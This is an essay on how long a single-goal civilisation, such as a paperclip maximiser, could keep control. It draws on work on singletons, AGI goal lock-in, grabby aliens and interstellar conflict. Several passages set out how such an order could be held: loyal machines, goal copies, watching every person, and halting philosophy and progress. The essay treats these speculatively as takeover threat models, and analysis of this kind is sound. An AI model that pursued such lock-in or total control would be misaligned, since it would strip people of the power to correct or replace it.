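A civilisation that is slower and weaker than others can still last if it never has to compete with them. A paperclip maximiser might take control of everything within reach before any rival arose there. It might also happen to be in a part of the universe that no aliens can reach. It would probably need both, since both aliens and its own colonies could become rivals.

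### One order with no rivals

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. But the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect each other.

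A singleton need not be a dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise leaves people alone, and a civilisation whose members all come to hold basically the same values. Since shared values can be enough, a galaxy of colonies that all wanted paperclips could be a singleton even if orders from the capital never arrived in time.

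Bostrom thinks some values may survive only in a singleton. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagines minds running on computers that compete for work. Minds that work all the time displace those that spend time on play, humour or love. Consciousness might disappear if minds handed over more and more of their thinking to efficient programs that felt nothing, and the economy could keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, by changing which kinds of mind do best.

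Suppose half of a civilisation's colonies care only about growth and grow by 2% a year, while the other half also make music and grow by 1.9%. A singleton could tax the first half by 0.05% of its wealth each year and give the money to the second. Both halves would then grow by about 1.95%, so the music-making colonies would keep their share of the civilisation's wealth. A singleton can therefore protect an added value from internal competition, but the civilisation would still grow more slowly than an outside rival that cared only about growth and grew by 2%.

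Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. People have moved from small bands to states and international organisations, and better surveillance and lie detection could extend this trend. He noted that cryptography might hinder some kinds of singleton by making central control harder.

### Holding on to a goal for millions of years

Becoming a singleton helps a paperclip maximiser only if the singleton keeps pursuing paperclips. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that machines able to do any human job would make it feasible to preserve almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not claim that anyone is likely to do this.

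They point out that governments have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new values or the government's own supporters turned on it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. An institution that ruled the whole world and used loyal machines for every essential task would have no foreign enemies on Earth, no ageing leaders and no human soldiers to mutiny. If it also used error correction and kept copies of its goal in many places, it would be very unlikely to lose the goal by accident.

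The institution would still have to apply the goal to unforeseen situations. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal in a mind that understands it. The institution would then explain each hard case to a fresh copy of this mind, which had had no chance to drift. It could also give several copies the same facts in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, something other than the goal would be influencing them.

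Supervisors that had learned less, and so were less likely to have drifted, would oversee the machines that had to learn on the job. Like Shulman's superorganisms, the institution could also reset and test its workers often. If an argument kept changing the goals of machines that heard it, the institution could keep other machines from hearing it. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress.

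A single-goal civilisation could afford to watch everybody else. When Finnveden and colleagues wrote, renting eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. They expected the price to fall a long way, so an institution could assign a loyal machine to watch each person using only a small part of the institution's output. They doubted this would be necessary, because it might be enough to stop outsiders from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for places the institution didn't yet govern.

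Small risks add up over such long periods. An institution with a 1% chance of losing control each century has about a 0.004% chance of keeping control for 100,000 years. But it could use its early centuries to become more secure, as Finnveden and colleagues propose. If it halved the risk every century, its chance of ever losing control would be about 2%.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if aliens didn't disturb it. They admit they can't rule out every source of value drift, and they accept that institutions which reflected freely might all end up behaving in similar ways. In that case, only an institution that refused to think about certain questions could keep an arbitrary goal, and a paperclip maximiser that foresaw the danger would have good reason to refuse.

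The argument starts with an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it shows only that a paperclip maximiser might keep such a position, not that it could win one against rivals.

### What it takes to restrain competition

A civilisation that wants to keep its added values has to stop pure expanders from arising inside it, or at least from growing strong. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with such values and limits on space colonisation, reproduction, technological progress and military power. He finds this frightening and compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

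He isn't sure that a civilisation could avoid competition altogether. The rulers would have to foresee conflicts and changes in their surroundings, and prevent selection among firms, factions and ideas as well as among colonies. There would also be constant pressure away from the civilisation's goal, because members who began to want power for its own sake might gain an advantage over those who wanted it only as a means.

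Carlsmith also warns that people who ask for top-down control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and may get something much worse. The result could be totalitarian or merely incompetent, with everybody alike and nobody allowed to try anything new. Bostrom makes the related point that when one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may leave, and others can see what went wrong. A singleton has no neighbours to correct it, so a good one might keep a variety of societies inside its borders.

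Despite these risks, Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining pure expanders a good deal. He is thinking of a civilisation with many values. A paperclip maximiser would have fewer worries, and would regret stagnation only if it led to fewer paperclips.

Distance makes control much harder. Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts a struggle between people who want to colonise the stars and people who want to keep central control. A government that fears what its colonies might become could forbid anyone to leave. One reader asked why a governor and garrison 25 light years away would keep obeying a capital that needed generations to send replacements. Another doubted that any ban could last, because thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea, and a ban on colonies would have to stop everyone forever.

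States have turned down expansion before. A third reader cited imperial Rome, whose rulers feared generals made popular by conquest, and Ming China, which sent great fleets as far as East Africa and then gave them up. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, an essay written for Arb Research after a couple of days' thought, proposes a compromise in which a government could send missions to collect resources and return, without leaving settlers it couldn't govern. This would be less efficient than using the resources where they were found, but the government would keep control of them.

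A paperclip maximiser would have little reason to stay in its home system. Suppose it could keep that system safely by banning colonies, while colonising the Milky Way carried a 99% chance that colonies whose goals had drifted would take everything, including the home system. With 100 billion stars to use, colonising would still produce about a billion times as many paperclips on average. A pure expander would take the same gamble if it wanted to grow as much as possible, but not if it cared mostly about survival. A plural-valued civilisation might also refuse, because people who already live well may not accept a 99% chance of ruin for billions more stars.

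### How far away are the rivals?

A civilisation that controls everything around it may still meet aliens. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin, McCarter and colleagues, 2021) estimates when this might happen. Its "loud", or "grabby", aliens expand, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

Life on Earth may have had to pass through several hard steps, each so unlikely that most planets never complete it. If there are *n* such steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. The universe is less than 14 billion years old and some stars will last for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early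 arrival by supposing that grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, after which no one like us can appear.

Hanson and colleagues estimated two of the model's three parameters from evidence on Earth. They based the number of hard steps on the history of life here, and the rate at which grabby civilisations appear on the date at which humanity appeared. They inferred the third, expansion speed, to be very high, because we would otherwise expect to see some of these civilisations in the sky. If one started a billion light years away and spread at 90% of the speed of light, its first light would reach us only about 110 million years before the civilisation arrived.

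On these assumptions, grabby aliens already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and a civilisation expanding from Earth would meet some in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If both frontiers moved at nearly the speed of light, they would now be 400 million to 4 billion light years apart, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Robin Hanson described a universe that starts empty and fills up over a few billion years, after which its civilisations have about 100 billion years to deal with each other.

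The estimate depends on humanity having appeared early in the universe's history. Our timing would be much less surprising if life needed fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable for more than about 50 billion years.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reached a different view in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The paradox is that a universe with so many stars seems to contain nobody else. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins, using one best guess for each. Sandberg and colleagues showed how misleading these single guesses can be. Suppose there are nine factors, each equal to one in ten. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations. If each factor could instead be anything from zero to one in five, with every value equally likely, the average would still be 100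 civilisations, but there would be about a 21% chance that the galaxy had none.

The real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how easily life begins. When Sandberg and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty and for the lack of visible aliens, they found a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Any neighbours might also be too far away to compete with, since ships leaving today could reach only about 3% of the volume we can see.

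Carlsmith finds this more natural than the grabby aliens argument, which he calls "very fancy". His main guess is that life is extremely rare in a very big universe, and he would not be surprised if there were nobody else within reach. One AI safety researcher, heavily influenced by Hanson, expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away. On that view, a young civilisation has rivals but also has a very long time to prepare for them.

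### When a restrained civilisation meets an unrestrained one

A questioner at Carlsmith's talk worried that a civilisation might restrain competition by suppressing its own power-seekers to keep its values, and then meet aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that if it met fully grown power maximisers, it would lose or get caught in wasteful arms races, but he hoped there would be none.

The danger depends on how the civilisation kept control. One that had banned colonies might face a nearby rival with a thousand stars. Even if each unit of defence counted for ten units of attack, the rival would have about a 99% chance of winning in the simple contest model. The best hope for the civilisation without colonies would be that it wasn't worth conquering. Readers of Hanson's post compared such a civilisation to Afghanistan or Switzerland, which survived because invading them was so much trouble.

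The AI safety researcher also guessed that if humanity never built superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance of evolved aliens eventually overrunning it and a 30% chance of an alien-built AI doing so, though he called these numbers very rough. He guessed that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with machines whose goals they failed to control. Some of the aliens that a paperclip maximiser met might therefore be other machines with arbitrary goals, and no freer of added values than it was.

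A civilisation that let its colonies expand but kept them under control would be in a better position. Suppose it spreads at half the speed of light because each colony has to pass inspection before it can found another. An uncontrolled rival starts at the same time, a billion light years away, and spreads at 90% of the speed of light. When they meet, the controlled civilisation has covered only 36% of the distance between them. With a head start of 500 million years, it would have covered 52%. If defenders have the advantage in interstellar war, it could keep the territory it had reached.

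Stopping technological progress to prevent value drift would be risky for a civilisation if a rival kept inventing for another billion years, but much less risky if the civilisation had already discovered nearly everything useful.

The best policy therefore depends on how likely aliens are. Suppose that a civilisation that allows colonies has a 50% chance of keeping control of them and a 50% chance of surviving any aliens it meets. If it bans colonies, these chances become 80% and 5%. The table shows its overall chance of survival.

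| Policy | 60% chance that no aliens are within reach | 10% chance that no aliens are within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Allow colonies | 40% | 28% |
| Ban colonies | 50% | 12% |

With these made-up numbers, a civilisation that wanted only to survive should ban colonies if it thought the chance of being alone was more than about 41%. A paperclip maximiser would allow colonies in either case to get the extra metal. But the maximiser may not have to choose between safety at home and strength abroad, since copies that share its goal need little policing. A civilisation with many values would face that choice more often.

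After one successful meeting, a single-goal civilisation would still face the same danger with each new civilisation it met. The danger would eventually end, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will leave each group of galaxies able to reach only a few dozen of its nearest neighbours. An institution that ruled its whole group by then would never have to deal with outsiders again.

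### Older civilisations acting together

A newcomer might meet a group of civilisations that already had rules for dealing with each other. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever has the most influence at the largest scale, which might include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods or beings who run our world as a simulation. He suggests that its members may have agreed on norms, and that anyone who builds a superintelligence has moral and practical reasons to make it a good cosmic citizen.

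Bostrom's earlier paper on singletons describes how such norms could be self-enforcing. A moral code might require its followers to treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough agents followed it and could check on each other, the rest would do better by joining. A civilisation that seized its neighbours' stars would then lose the goodwill of everyone else who followed the code.

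Suppose ten established civilisations each have 30 units of military strength near the border, and an aggressive newcomer has 100. The newcomer could probably defeat them one at a time, but together they would have three times its strength. But each would prefer the others to do the fighting, and a call for help might take millions of years to arrive. An alliance would work only if its members had agreed in advance what to do and trusted each other to do it.

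An alliance like this would threaten aggressive civilisations whatever their goals. A paperclip maximiser would follow the code if that led to more paperclips, and a pure expander that wanted to survive would follow it too. Carlsmith's locusts would probably break it, and their lack of any other goal would then be the handicap. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether a cosmic host exists. If life is as rare as Carlsmith suspects, a paperclip maximiser may never meet anyone who could enforce the rules.
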